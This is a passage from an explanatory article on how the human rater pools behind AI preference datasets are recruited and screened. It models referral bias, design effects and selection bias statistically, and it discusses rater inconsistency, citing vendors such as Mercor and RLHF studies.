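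Newer screening relies partly on AI. For the generalist job, Mercor asked applicants for a résumé and a three-minute conversation with an AI interviewer, followed by a paid assessment. According to Contrary Research, the company had helped employers evaluate more than 468,000 applicants by February 2025. If a pool that size were split evenly between two groups, a one-percentage-point difference in pass rates would change the outcome for about 2,300 people. An auditor should ask which version of the interviewer assessed each batch and how pass rates differed between groups, because nobody could notice a difference that small from individual interviews.

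### Who stayed, and who did most of the work

The dataset reflects the raters who keep working after they pass the test to join the pool, and some leave because of the conditions. Foody said that after the crowdsourcing company hired its 1,000 people through Mercor, Mercor received many complaints that they weren't getting paid. People who need the money soonest are probably the first to quit when pay is late, and a survey of those still working would miss them.

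Vendors also dismiss people, and Mercor warns that it is unlikely to rehire anyone it has removed from a project. In Conversations with Tyler's *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work*, Foody said that AI models help the company spot experts who are tired or not trying. A model trained on earlier raters' work might also flag an unusual opinion as carelessness. Foody wants some disagreement among experts, at least in subjects such as poetry, so Mercor does not seem to regard every dissenter as a bad worker. But nobody can check which dissenters it dismissed unless it keeps their labels and the reason for each dismissal.

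Dates also help distinguish the effects of new instructions from those of new raters. OpenAI revised its instructions while InstructGPT's raters were working, so a difference between early and late labels could come from either change. Instructions and layout can noticeably affect labels on their own. Slides for *AAPOR short course 2026*, a class for survey researchers, describe an experiment with five designs of the same labelling task. Raters marked between 52% and 59% of items as offensive, depending on the design.

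The last record is a count of labels per rater. InstructGPT's reward model learned from rankings on 33,207 prompts, or about 830 for each of 40 contractors if they shared the work equally. Without individual counts, readers can't tell whether they did or whether five people supplied half. Vendors have a commercial reason to concentrate the work. Foody told Lenny's Podcast that in a group of 100 experts, the top 10% often account for most of the improvement in a model. He was describing his company's selling point, and improving a model more isn't the same as supplying more labels, but a vendor that believes his claim will try to give those ten people more work.

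### Specialists who write rubrics

Until recently, an audit could concentrate on people who compared answers. Under Mercor's *Example RLHF guidelines*, an expert writes a prompt, ranks several answers to it and explains the ranking. By September 2025, Foody was describing a general move towards having specialists write rubrics, which are lists of criteria with points attached. If a model is bad at marking up contracts, for example, a lawyer lists the problems a good markup should catch and assigns points to each. The model then attempts the task many times, a grader model scores every attempt against the list, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely.

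This work has become a large business. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reported in August that Mercor was paying 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day. Malone's *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* (2026) describes a shift during 2026 from routine data labelling to work by professionals, who review AI-generated work, evaluate answers and demonstrate how they approach a problem. Comparisons are still used. According to TBPN Digest, Foody said that laboratories increasingly get basic preferences from people's use of their products, which makes those users the sample. When the economist Tyler Cowen objected that a rubric may not be able to capture taste, Foody replied that people with good taste could still choose between pairs of answers.

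A rubric's author is a rater who decides, before any answers exist, which qualities the grading model will count in every attempt. In the two-group example, suppose a member of A writes a rubric favouring y with probability 0.7 and a member of B does so with probability 0.3. A pool that is 70% A will then favour y in 58% of its rubrics, the same share as in its comparisons. But if many raters compared y with y′, their votes would be divided and the reward gap would be small. If the prompt has a single rubric, its author's view decides which answer scores higher, and the gap may be large.

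Rubric authors can also come from a narrower group than the people who compare answers. For APEX, its benchmark of professional work, Mercor surveyed former employees of McKinsey, Bain, BCG and other top consulting firms about how they spent their time, then asked them to write matching tasks and rubrics. APEX is a test rather than a training dataset, but Foody regards the two as uses of the same kind of material. These authors know what a large consultancy expects from an analysis, which may differ from what a small shop owner wants when asking a model for business advice.

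An auditor needs to know who wrote each rubric, who revised it and how many prompts it covers. The record should also include who wrote the brief. Foody told Conversations with Tyler that when experts and ordinary users disagree about what makes a good poem, the decision is largely up to the laboratories' researchers and product leaders.

### Which laboratories disclose who their raters are

OpenAI has published raters' demographics, but only for particular studies. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) argued that a model's raters should include members of the groups it will affect. An optional survey of the study's raters found a range of backgrounds, but the raters were more likely to be White and American. OpenAI published a survey of InstructGPT's raters in 2022 and described the roughly 1,000 participants in *Collective alignment* in 2025. None of these disclosures covers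 the contractors who write rubrics or compare answers for the company's current products. Mercor's referral page gives the number of experts in its network (more than 100,000) and their average pay, but not their nationalities, ages or education.

If a demographic table comes from an anonymous survey like OpenAI's, researchers can't match the replies to the labels, even if the table is complete. They therefore can't work out whether the Filipino raters preferred different answers from the American ones, or how much of the dataset either group supplied. Anonymity does encourage honest replies, and it is especially important in a small pool. The InstructGPT table, for example, includes a nationality, Zimbabwean, that probably belonged to one person. A developer can make matching possible by asking raters for consent to store their demographic answers under the same coded identity as their labels.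 It can still protect raters' privacy by publishing only group totals, and only for groups large enough to protect the people in them.

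## Estimating how far the first recruits determine the pool

Referral records show who recruited whom, but not how much the first recruits affected the pool's makeup. In the two-group example, the pool is 70% A although the population is half A and half B. Starting with a rater from A could be enough to explain this imbalance, but only if raters strongly favoured their own group when referring others and few raters joined in any other way.

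### A model of referral between two groups

Suppose each new recruit belongs to the referrer's group with probability p and to the other group with probability 1 − p. Let a_t be the expected share of the seed's group in wave t, where wave 0 is the seed. Members of that group can enter the next wave through a referrer from either group, so

a_(t+1) = p × a_t + (1 − p) × (1 − a_t).

Subtracting 1/2 from both sides gives

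a_(t+1) − 1/2 = (2p − 1) × (a_t − 1/2).

Each wave therefore multiplies the group's surplus over one half by 2p − 1. The seed certainly belongs to its own group, so a_0 = 1 and

a_t = 1/2 + 1/2 × (2p − 1)^t.

The factor 2p − 1, written λ below, is the second eigenvalue of the table of referral probabilities. (The first is always 1.) If people refer others without regard to group, λ is 0, and if they refer only members of their own group, it is 1.

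Now let the seed be a member of A, and let everyone refer two people until the pool has 63 members.

| Wave | People | Expected share of A if p = 0.9 | Expected share of A if p = 0.7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 2 | 90% | 70% |
| 2 | 4 | 82% | 58% |
| 3 | 8 | 76% | 53% |
| 4 | 16 | 70% | 51% |
| 5 | 32 | 66% | 51% |
| Whole pool | 63 | 71% | 53% |

With p = 0.9, the pool is about 71% A on average, close to the 70% in the running example, and 58% of its labels would favour y. With p = 0.7, people pick someone from their own group more than twice as often as someone from the other, but the pool is only 53% A and 51% of its labels would favour y.

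The expected share of A also depends on how many people each person refers. If p stays at 0.9 and the pool at 63 people, but each person refers only one other, the chain runs to wave 62 and the expected share of A is 54%. If the seed instead refers all 62 others directly, the expected share is 90%. Respondent-driven sampling limits the number of coupons each person receives, which guards against one person recruiting so much of the pool.

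Making the pool larger helps only slowly. If everyone refers two people and the process continues to wave 9, the pool grows to 1,023 people but is still 59% A.

### The critical threshold

The 71% figure is an average over pools that start from a member of A. If the seed is equally likely to come from either group, the average over all pools is 50%, but any one pool can be far from it. Statisticians measure this extra variability with the design effect, the ratio of an estimate's variance to its variance under simple random sampling of the same size.

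*Network driven sampling; a critical threshold for design effects* (Rohe, 2017) derives a formula for the variance. If p = 0.9 and each person refers two others, the formula gives a design effect of about 18 for 63 people and 64 for 1,023. Increasing the sample sixteenfold therefore only roughly halves the standard error of A's share, from 27 percentage points to 12.5, whereas under simple random sampling it would fall to a quarter of its original value. With p = 0.7, the design effect is 2.7 for 63 people and levels off at about 2.9 as the sample grows.

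The two cases fall on either side of a threshold. If people refer m others on average, the design effect keeps growing with the sample whenever

m > 1 / λ².

Each additional wave multiplies the number of people by about m, which would divide the variance by m if they were independent. But people in the same referral tree resemble one another, and the covariance between two of them is proportional to λ^d, where d is the number of referral steps between them. An extra wave typically adds two steps to that path, one at each end, which multiplies the covariance by λ². If λ² is greater than 1/m, the covariance falls more slowly than the number of people rises, and it eventually accounts for nearly all the variance.

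With two referrals each, the threshold is at λ = 0.71, or p = 0.85. Above it, more data still reduces the error, but more slowly. With p = 0.9, a developer with a large pool would need about 8.6 times as many people to halve the standard error, instead of the usual four. If raters averaged ten successful referrals each, the threshold would fall to p = 0.66.

Yan, Hanlon and colleagues (2020), in *Asymptotic seed bias in respondent-driven sampling*, simulated a case well above the threshold, with p at 0.95 and a population that was half HIV-positive and half HIV-negative. Each person referred one, two or three others, two on average, until the sample had 1,000 people. Over 10,000 runs, the sample proportions formed two peaks, one from samples with an HIV-positive seed and one from samples with an HIV-negative seed, instead of clustering around the true 50%. Yan and colleagues also proved that,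 above the threshold, the bias from the seed shrinks at the same rate as the random error, so it never becomes negligible by comparison. A developer has only one pool and can't tell from its size which peak it belongs to.

### Correcting the estimate

A statistical method called generalised least squares (GLS) can remove most of this dependence. It weights people by their place in the referral tree, choosing the weights that minimise the estimate's variance. *Generalized least squares can overcome the critical threshold in respondent-driven sampling* (Roch and Rohe, 2017) proved that when everyone refers two people, the variance of the GLS estimate falls in proportion to 1/n even above the threshold.

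In the two-group model, GLS compares each recruit with the referrer. If members of A score 1 and members of B score 0, then with p = 0.9 a recruit's expected score is 0.9 when the referrer is from A and 0.1 when the referrer is from B. Subtracting 0.8 times the referrer's score leaves 0.1 in both cases, so the result no longer depends on who did the referring. Dividing by 1 − 0.8 gives 0.5, the true share of A.

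Only the seed, who has no referrer, still biases the estimate, and that bias shrinks as the pool grows. Under Yan and colleagues' formula for GLS, the expected estimate falls from 71% A to 56% for the 63-person pool, and from 59% to just over 50% for a pool of 1,023. In their simulation, the GLS estimates formed a single peak whichever group the seed came from.

In the 63-person pool, these weights are negative for everyone in waves 1 to 4, because the calculation counts each person's score once as a recruit and then subtracts 0.8 of it for each of the two people they referred. Negative weights are acceptable in a survey, though the estimate occasionally comes out above 100%. A developer couldn't safely apply them to training labels, because a negative weight would train the reward model to contradict the rater. GLS is therefore more useful for estimating what the population prefers than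 for repairing the training data.

The Volz-Heckathorn estimator, an older and more widely used correction, deals with a different problem. So far both groups have favoured their own members equally. Suppose members of A refer their own group 95% of the time and members of B do so 85% of the time. The eigenvalue is still 0.8 (0.95 + 0.85 − 1), but the share of A now settles at 75%, whichever group the seed came from, and more waves would not bring it to 50%.

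This would happen if members of A had three times as many contacts as members of B and everyone referred contacts at random, since well-connected people have more chances to receive a referral. The Volz-Heckathorn estimator compensates by weighting each person by 1/d, where d is the number of contacts they report in the population:

estimate = sum of (y_i / d_i) divided by sum of (1 / d_i).

Here y_i is person i's answer. If everyone has the same number of contacts, the weights are equal and the formula is the ordinary average, so the 63-person pool would still come out 71% A. Yan and colleagues proved that above the threshold, the Volz-Heckathorn estimate still depends on the seed, as the ordinary average does.

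### Simulations on more realistic networks

The two-group model lets the same person join twice, which real studies don't allow. Gile and Handcock dropped that assumption in *Respondent-Driven Sampling*. They simulated networks of 1,000 people with about seven contacts each, 20% of them "infected", and drew samples of 500 by referral. They used the Volz-Heckathorn estimator throughout.

When seeds were chosen without regard to infection, 20 seeds followed for four waves did about as well as 6 seeds followed for six waves. When all the seeds came from one group, the shorter chains were more biased. Raising homophily made that bias far worse, and it multiplied the variance by 3.5 even when the seeds were unbiased.

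A vendor could reduce the bias by discarding the early waves, which resemble the seeds most, but in a small population this could overcorrect. Dropping the seeds and the first wave removed nearly all the bias, but dropping the second wave as well created bias in the opposite direction. The infected seeds had already recruited many of the 200 infected people, who could not join again, so the later waves contained too few of them.

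Gile and Handcock also made people 20% more likely to choose an infected contact than an uninfected one. This raised the estimates by about the same amount whatever the seeds were, so diverse seeds can't correct a preference that operates at every referral.

*Bias-Variance and Breadth-Depth Tradeoffs in Respondent-Driven Sampling* (Nesterko and Blitzstein, 2018) found that seed selection was a minor factor in whether the Volz-Heckathorn estimator or the ordinary average does better. This does not contradict the work on seeds, because the study only tested how seeds affect the comparison between estimators, and it never took all the seeds from one group. It compared two ways of choosing seeds, giving everyone an equal chance or giving people with more contacts a higher chance. Even between these two methods, the average squared error of the ordinary average differed on one set of networks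 with homophily, at 14.5 under the first and 8.8 under the second.

Their main finding was that, on networks with homophily, the ordinary average had smaller errors than the Volz-Heckathorn estimator in every setting. With equal-chance seeds in the example above, the error was 14.5 for the ordinary average and 46.5 for Volz-Heckathorn. People near the middle of the range had the most contacts in these networks, so weighting by 1/d gave the least weight to the most typical people. Volz-Heckathorn did better on networks where people with high values had more contacts, unless they deliberately referred people unlike themselves. A vendor that doesn't know how many contacts its raters have may therefore lose little by using the ordinary average, but that average can still be inaccurate.

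The groups may also differ in size and in how well connected they are. In *Unequal Opportunities in Multi-hop Referral Programs*, Zhang and Chaintreau (2021) simulated schemes in which people who are referred can refer others. They used four real networks and recorded the minority's share of those reached at the first and second steps. German speakers made up 7% of one network, which linked English- and German-speaking users of the streaming site Twitch. When people referred a random contact, German speakers were 5.6% of those reached at the first step and 5.9% at the second. When people referred their best-connected contact, the figures were 3.0% and 0.2%.

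The same rule had a different effect on a network of computer scientists, 19% of them women. When people referred their best-connected contact, women made up 16.4% of those reached at the first step and 17.0% at the second. So you can't tell from the first step whether the second will reduce or increase the imbalance. For referrals without a fixed limit, Zhang and Chaintreau's theory predicts that the second step reduces the imbalance when the minority is small and has many ties to the majority. If those ties are rare, the minority's share at the second step approaches zero.

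They also tried a rule, similar to a hiring bonus, under which people refer the contact most likely to accept. On the Twitch network, the German speakers' share rose from 5.6% to 6.4%. In the simulation, however, both language groups were equally likely to accept, and two groups may not be equally likely to pass a vendor's screening test.

### Screening can compound

In the symmetric two-group model, referral brings the pool closer to an even split with every wave, but repeated screening can move it further away. Suppose 500 members of each group apply, and 60% of the remaining members of A and 40% of the remaining members of B pass each round of screening. Each round then multiplies the ratio of A to B by 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. The pool is 60% A after one round, 69% after two, and 77% after three, when 108 members of A and 32 of B remain.

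The rounds might be an entry test, a trial project and a later review of each rater's work. The calculation assumes that, within each group, passing one round doesn't make a person more likely to pass the next. If all three rounds measured exactly the same thing, everyone who passed the first would pass the others too, and the pool would stay at 60% A. Real screening probably produces a pool that is between 60% and 77% A.

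Screening and referral can also reinforce each other if recruits must pass the test before they can refer anyone. Suppose the same pass rates apply once to every new recruit. If people refer without regard to group, each new wave is 60% A. With p = 0.7 the share of A settles at 66%, and with p = 0.9 at 83%, whichever group the seed came from. Because more members of A pass in one wave, more of the people referred for the next wave are from A. Diverse seeds would delay this outcome but not prevent it.

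Whether the result is a problem depends on the raters' purpose. Screening raters for agreement with the designers, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, suits Coyne's extension model but not a pool meant to represent a population.

Removing raters can change the labels. In two RLHF datasets, *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* identified raters who answered very inconsistently. Excluding them reversed the majority's judgement of harmfulness on 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. The filter targeted inconsistency, not disagreement with researchers, and may have removed careless answers. It still shows that deciding whose answers to keep can affect the result as much as deciding whom to recruit.

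### How well the model fits rater pools

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of p for the raters behind a preference dataset. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), a paper on rater disagreement, warns that narrow or opaque selection of raters can amplify bias in models trained on their labels. But without p, a developer can't calculate how much of that bias comes from referral.

The closest available evidence is Yin and colleagues' 2015 map of contacts between workers on Mechanical Turk. Indian workers were 13% of the connected workers but, on average, 78% of an Indian worker's contacts. If Indian and other workers had about the same number of contacts, only about 3% of the other workers' contacts would have been Indian. The eigenvalue for nationality would then be roughly 0.78 − 0.03 = 0.75, a little above the threshold for two referrals each. This calculation is rough and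 can't replace a count of actual referrals.

Real pools also start from many people. If seven of ten seeds come from A, the initial surplus is 0.2 instead of 0.5. With p = 0.9, and with each seed starting a tree of 63 people, the combined pool would be about 58% A. Adverts dilute the seeds' influence further. If half of every wave came from adverts that reached both groups equally, each wave would keep only 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 of the previous wave's surplus, the same fraction as with p = 0.7 and no adverts. Referral alone therefore explains a pool that is 70% A only if nearly all the seeds come from A, people strongly favour their own group, and few recruits arrive by other routes. Uneven pass rates or eligibility rules could produce the same pool more easily.

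The assumption that people can join more than once matters less when the pool is a small part of the population. Rohe simulated samples of up to 500 from networks of 10,000 people and found about the same threshold whether or not anyone could be sampled twice. The assumption matters more for narrow specialties, where a vendor may recruit a large share of the qualified people. In Gile and Handcock's simulations, preventing people from being sampled twice reduced the bias from the first recruits, because a group that had already supplied many recruits began to run out of new ones.

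Some corrections also require information that vendors may not have. *Network Model-Assisted Inference from Respondent-Driven Sampling Data* (2018) describes an estimator designed to remove seed bias. It simulates referrals from the actual seeds through networks that resemble the population's, and uses the results to estimate each person's chance of entering the sample. It requires the size of the population, each participant's number of contacts, and at least an estimate of how many of those contacts belong to each group. HIV researchers can ask participants about their contacts, but a vendor may know only who clicked a referral link. The population of people who could judge chatbot answers also has no obvious boundary.

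### Checks a vendor could run

Referral records are enough for a rough estimate of λ. Suppose members of A made 700 referrals, of which 630 brought in other members of A, and members of B made 300, of which 30 brought in members of A. Then

λ = 630/700 − 30/300 = 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

For more than two groups, Roch and Rohe put the counts in a square table with referrers as rows and recruits as columns. They average the two counts for each pair of groups, one for each direction of referral, then divide each entry by the square root of the product of the two groups' totals and calculate the eigenvalues. They advise choosing groups in which recruits closely resemble their referrers. For a rater pool, grouping by former employer or university may work better than grouping by age or gender.

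To compare λ with the threshold, the vendor also needs m, the number of referrals per person, which it can calculate by dividing the size of each wave by the size of the one before. This gives two in the 63-person pool, where everyone who had time to refer brought in two people. Dividing all 62 referrals by all 63 people gives just under one, which is too low because the latest recruits, about half the pool, haven't referred anyone yet.

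Each group's share of each wave helps show where an imbalance came from. If A's share falls from 90% to 82% to 76%, the seeds probably caused much of A's surplus, which is fading. If it stays near 70% in every wave, the cause is more likely to be something that affects every wave, such as the screening test, the wording of adverts or a difference in how many contacts people have.

Gile, Johnston and Salganik (2012), in *Diagnostics for Respondent-driven Sampling*, developed other checks and tried them on 12 studies in the Dominican Republic with 3,866 participants. Some of the checks rely on a study having several seeds. A vendor could similarly calculate A's share separately for the recruits descended from each seed. If the shares remain far apart after many waves, referrals are rarely crossing between the groups. But this can't reveal a group that no seed's chain reached, so the vendor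 would still have to compare the pool with outside figures for the target population.

Gile and colleagues also looked for signs that recruiters were running out of new people. At 6 of the 12 sites, at least a quarter of the participants who returned for a follow-up interview had tried to give a coupon to someone who had already taken part. Three of the studies stopped short of their target size because participants couldn't find anyone else to recruit. A vendor could count how many referral invitations go to people who already have accounts. A rising count would suggest that members are running out of new people they know to invite, even if the vendor's network is large.

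Crawford and colleagues showed that referral counts can't separate homophily from preferential recruitment. The vendor needs only the combined effect to forecast the pool's make-up, but the remedy depends on the cause. Asking raters to refer more widely won't help much if they don't know anyone unlike themselves.

A low λ is only weak evidence that the first recruits had little effect on the pool. The usual variance formulas assume that a recruit's group depends on the referrer's group but not on any earlier link in the chain. Verdery, Mouw and colleagues (2015), in *Network Structure and Biased Variance Estimation in Respondent Driven Sampling*, tested this assumption on five characteristics in 215 university and school networks. It failed in every network, yet most of the referral samples they simulated on those networks passed a test for it. Standard variance estimates were too low, and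 the amount of homophily poorly predicted the size of the error. A vendor might find little homophily by nationality but miss close ties between raters who had worked for the same employer, because it hadn't recorded their past employers.

Rohe offers a partial remedy for confidence intervals that are too narrow. An earlier method simulated new samples as single chains, in which everyone refers one person, so it missed the variability that branching adds. In Rohe's simulations, intervals that should have contained the true value 90% of the time did so as little as 10% of the time when the groups rarely referred each other. Rohe's method keeps the shape of the actual referral tree and redraws each person's group using the observed referral rates. A vendor can also use it with guessed rates before recruiting to see how much the pool might vary.

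The most direct check uses the labels, because raters may share their referrers' tastes without sharing any characteristic recorded on a form. The vendor would ask both people in a referral to judge some of the same pairs of answers, then check whether they agree more often than two unrelated raters do. In the running example with p = 0.9, a referrer and recruit would agree on y and y′ 56% of the time, and two raters picked at random from the pool would agree 51% of the time. The vendor would need at least several hundred referrals to detect a five-point gap reliably, but a large vendor may already have that many.

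## Counting how much independent information the labels contain

People who refer one another tend to be alike, so a pool that grew by referral contains less information than its size suggests. Labels from the same person are usually even more alike. A rater who likes detailed answers will keep choosing them, so that person's thousandth label adds very little to what the first hundred showed about people in general. The number of comparisons in a dataset therefore overstates how much evidence it contains.

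### Many labels from few raters

*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives the standard correction for observations that come in clusters, which the survey statistician Leslie Kish published in 1965:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × rho.

Here m is the number of labels per rater. The intraclass correlation, rho, is the share of the labels' total variance that comes from differences between raters. If all raters have the same tendencies, rho is 0 and every label counts in full. If raters differ and each one always gives the same answer, rho is 1 and each rater's labels together count as one label. The effective sample size is the number of labels divided by the design effect.

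Suppose 50 raters supply 100,000 labels, 2,000 each, on pairs in which one answer is detailed and the other brief, and that rho is 0.05. If the raters choose the detailed answer half the time on average, their individual rates have a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. The design effect is 1 + 1,999 × 0.05 = 100.95, so the 100,000 labels are worth about 990 independent ones. The 95% margin of error for the average rate is about 3.1 percentage points, ten times the 0.3 points calculated from the raw count.

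More labels from the same 50 people would hardly help, because the effective sample size can never exceed the number of raters divided by rho, which is 1,000 here. Spreading the same 100,000 labels over more people helps a great deal:

| Raters | Labels per rater | Effective sample size |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 2,000 | 990 |
| 500 | 200 | 9,100 |
| 5,000 | 20 | 51,300 |

The value of rho depends on the question, so a dataset doesn't have a single effective sample size. Raters may differ a lot in how much detail they like and hardly at all in whether they prefer a correct sum to an incorrect one.

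In the two-group example, suppose 140 raters from A and 60 from B each label 50 pairs on which the groups split 0.7 to 0.3. The difference between the groups alone makes rho about 0.14, so the 10,000 labels contain about as much information as 1,290 independent ones. The 95% confidence interval around 0.58 then runs from about 0.55 to 0.61, instead of the 0.57 to 0.59 obtained by treating the labels as independent. The wider interval still excludes the true value of 0.50, because allowing for clustering widens the interval without moving its centre.

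Ignoring differences between raters can make a result look far more certain than it is. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), a paper on benchmarks for emotional text in several languages, three raters scored eight systems on 290 items. When the leftover scatter in the scores was used as the measure of noise, the F statistic (the ratio of variation between systems to noise) was 18.62, far more than chance would produce. But the raters favoured different systems. When the analysis treated them as a sample from a larger population and used their disagreement about the systems as the measure of noise, F fell to 0.59, well within what chance would produce. The 6,960 scores therefore couldn't identify a best system, though three raters are too few to show that the systems are equally good.

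AI judges can be even more repetitive. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had language models rate each item ten times. On one benchmark, the ten ratings held as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings, depending on the model and prompt.

### How concentrated the work is

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., 2022) describes an extreme case from Anthropic's early work. The researchers invited US workers on Mechanical Turk to talk to their models and choose between replies. By the time the researchers decided whom to keep, roughly 20 workers had supplied about 80% of the data. They considered only these prolific workers, evaluated them by the sophistication and variety of their conversations, and continued working with the ones they selected.

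Anthropic later added freelancers from Upwork, so the 80% share may not hold for the finished datasets. If it did hold for the 44,000 helpfulness comparisons in the core dataset, 20 people would have supplied 35,200 of them. With rho at 0.05, those labels would carry about as much information as 400 independent ones.

When workloads differ, *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* suggests using the average number of labels per rater for m. That is reasonable if the differences are mild, but it can greatly overstate the effective sample size in a case like Anthropic's. Suppose 100 raters supply 100,000 labels, with 20 of them supplying 4,000 each and the other 80 supplying 250 each. The average is 1,000 labels per rater, which gives an effective sample size of about 1,960. But most of the labels come from the raters who supplied 4,000 each. Weighting the average by labels raises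 m to 3,250 and lowers the effective sample size to about 610.

Newer public datasets spread the work more widely. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* introduced the Community Alignment dataset, in which the median rater made 67 comparisons. If rho is 0.05, these are worth about 16 independent labels. The busiest rater completed 249 conversations, or roughly 640 comparisons at the median rater's pace. That is nearly ten times as many comparisons, but they are worth only about 19 independent labels. The instructions asked raters for their own opinions and gave them no rubric, which suits a dataset about how people differ but probably raises rho.

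MultiPref falls in between. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), 227 raters supplied the dataset's four labels per comparison, or about 184 labels per rater. At the same rho, its 41,844 labels are equivalent to about 4,100 independent ones. A developer who could afford only half as many labels would get more information by keeping all 227 raters and halving their workloads (about 3,800 effective labels) than by keeping half the raters at full workload (about 2,100).

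The 0.05 in these calculations is an assumption, and few datasets would allow a better estimate. Jha looked for datasets that could be used to compare groups of raters and found that HelpSteer2, another public preference dataset, gives combined scores without identifying the raters. PRISM identifies its raters, but no two of them judged the same item, so a rater's tastes are hard to separate from the conversations that person had.

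### Bias that no sample size removes

The clustering formula treats the raters as a random draw from the target population, so it leaves out selection bias.

Meng derives the size of the resulting error in a few lines. Give everyone in the population a number R, which is 1 if they take part and 0 if they don't. The average of R is f, the fraction of the population sampled. The sample average equals the population average of R times the answer, divided by f. Subtracting the true average leaves the covariance between R and the answer, divided by f. A covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of R is √(f(1 − f)), so

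error = (correlation between taking part and the answer) × s × √((1 − f) / f),

where s is the standard deviation of the answers. This is the three-factor formula from the first section with f in place of n / N. It is an exact identity that holds however the sample came about, provided that the recorded answers are accurate.

The identity leads to a second kind of effective sample size, which counts bias as well as random error. A simple random sample of k people has an average squared error of s² / k. Setting this equal to the square of the error above gives

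k = f / ((1 − f) × correlation²).

Suppose 3,000 raters represent 258 million adults, and the correlation between being in the pool and giving a particular answer is 0.001. Then the effective sample size, k, is about 12. On a question that divides the population evenly, the pool's average would be off by about 15 percentage points.

The correlation of 0.001 is small mainly because almost nobody is a rater. In this example, it means that people on one side of the question are about 1.8 times as likely to take part as people on the other, which is enough to produce a 15-point error.

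For the two-group example, the same calculation needs only the error, 0.08, and the standard deviation, 0.5, and gives an effective sample size of at most (0.5 / 0.08)² = 39. A pool that is 70% A, whether it has 300 raters or 30,000, can't estimate the population's preference between y and y′ more accurately than 39 randomly chosen people giving one label each. The error is the same at both sizes, but the correlation would be ten times higher in the larger pool, so a developer can't take a correlation from one survey and apply it to a pool of a different size.

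Elections can be used to check survey estimates because the votes are eventually counted. For the 2016 US presidential election, Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between taking part in a survey and supporting Donald Trump. At that correlation, answers from 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, estimate his support only about as accurately as a random sample of about 400. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) applied the same framework to a 2024 poll. The poll's errors for Trump exceeded ten standard errors in states with the largest samples, such as California and Texas, but were within the expected range in Vermont and Wyoming. This pattern can arise even if the bias was no worse in the larger states, because a larger sample reduces the standard error without reducing the bias.

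### The vaccine surveys

The Facebook survey that Bradley and colleagues examined shows how much the two kinds of effective sample size can differ. In late May 2021, the survey estimated that 70% of people had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine, while the official figure was 53%, according to Harvard (2021).

The survey's reported design effect was at most 1.5. Correcting for it would reduce 250,000 weekly responses to about 170,000, but that correction covers only random error. When bias was also counted, the effective sample size in April was below 10. A developer who reports an effective sample size for a preference dataset should therefore say whether it accounts for bias as well as random error.

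Matching the population on a few demographic characteristics didn't remove the bias. The Facebook survey under-represented people without a college degree by nearly 20 percentage points, and its weights didn't adjust for education or race, which explains part of the error. But the Census Bureau's survey adjusted for both and still overstated vaccine uptake by more than ten points in late May. Bradley and colleagues suggest that political partisanship may have contributed, since it is related to both vaccination and answering surveys. A rater pool could likewise match the census on education and race and still differ from the population in its tastes.

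Researchers who ran the Facebook survey replied to an earlier version of the study in *Big data, big problems* (2021). They objected that the framework doesn't account for errors other than sampling bias, and that the correlation can rise without the sampling getting any worse. They also argued that a survey can be suitable for tracking trends even if its estimates of the level are wrong. The evidence on that point is mixed. The survey's ranking of states agreed poorly with the official one in March (a rank correlation of 0.31) but much better in May (0.78). But its error grew from a few percentage points in January to 17 in May, so it exaggerated the rise in vaccination.

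Surveys in India and Germany also had large errors. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* reports that in India, the international version of the Facebook survey had an average error of 37% with a median of 25,000 responses, while a survey with a median of 2,700 responses had an average error of 14%. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* checked 34 German surveys of people aged 18 to 59. The median error was 9.8 percentage points, and 29 surveys differed significantly from the official rate.

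Even careful surveys no longer come close to a textbook random sample. Bradley (2023), in *Quantifying and mitigating selection bias in probability and nonprobability samples*, notes that response rates to Pew Research Center's telephone surveys fell from 37% in 1997 to 6% in 2018. Bradley concludes that every survey has some selection bias, so researchers should ask how much there is and whether they can correct it. The amount is hard to measure for rater pools because no agency counts people's preferences among chatbot answers the way health agencies count vaccine doses. A developer would need an outside benchmark, such as a smaller random sample of people judging the same pairs.

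### Separating disagreement from noise

A low rho isn't necessarily a good sign. If raters chose answers by tossing a coin, rho would be 0 and 100,000 labels would count as 100,000 independent labels, but they would contain no information about anyone's preferences.

*Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (2026) uses a statistical model that splits each rating into an effect of the dialogue, an effect of the rater and a remainder. The model can identify raters who are harsher than others overall. But if each person rates each dialogue only once, the remainder combines a rater's settled opinion of that dialogue with chance variation that would not recur if they rated it again.

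Asking the same person twice can separate them, because a settled opinion produces the same answer both times and chance variation often doesn't.

In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues checked whether raters gave similar items similar scores in two existing datasets with 100-point scales. PRISM's raters scored model answers, and PluriHarms's 100 raters scored how harmful prompts were. A pair of similar items counted as inconsistent if the same person's scores for them differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (36%) in PluriHarms. The median rater was inconsistent on 56% of their own pairs in PRISM and 37% in PluriHarms. The overall PRISM rate depends heavily on which pairs are included, and was 55% on a wider set of about 44,000 pairs.

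Some of this apparent inconsistency may reflect real preferences, because only 65 of the 136 PRISM pairs involved identical answers, and someone who scores different answers differently may prefer one of them. The strictest test also required the answers to come from the same model. In the 44 pairs that met it, the two scores differed by 35 points on average. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, another person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls at 100 for harm, and a reworded version of it at 0.

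To compare raters, Ghafouri and colleagues calculated an inconsistency ratio for PluriHarms. They sorted prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and used only themes in which a rater had scored at least five prompts:

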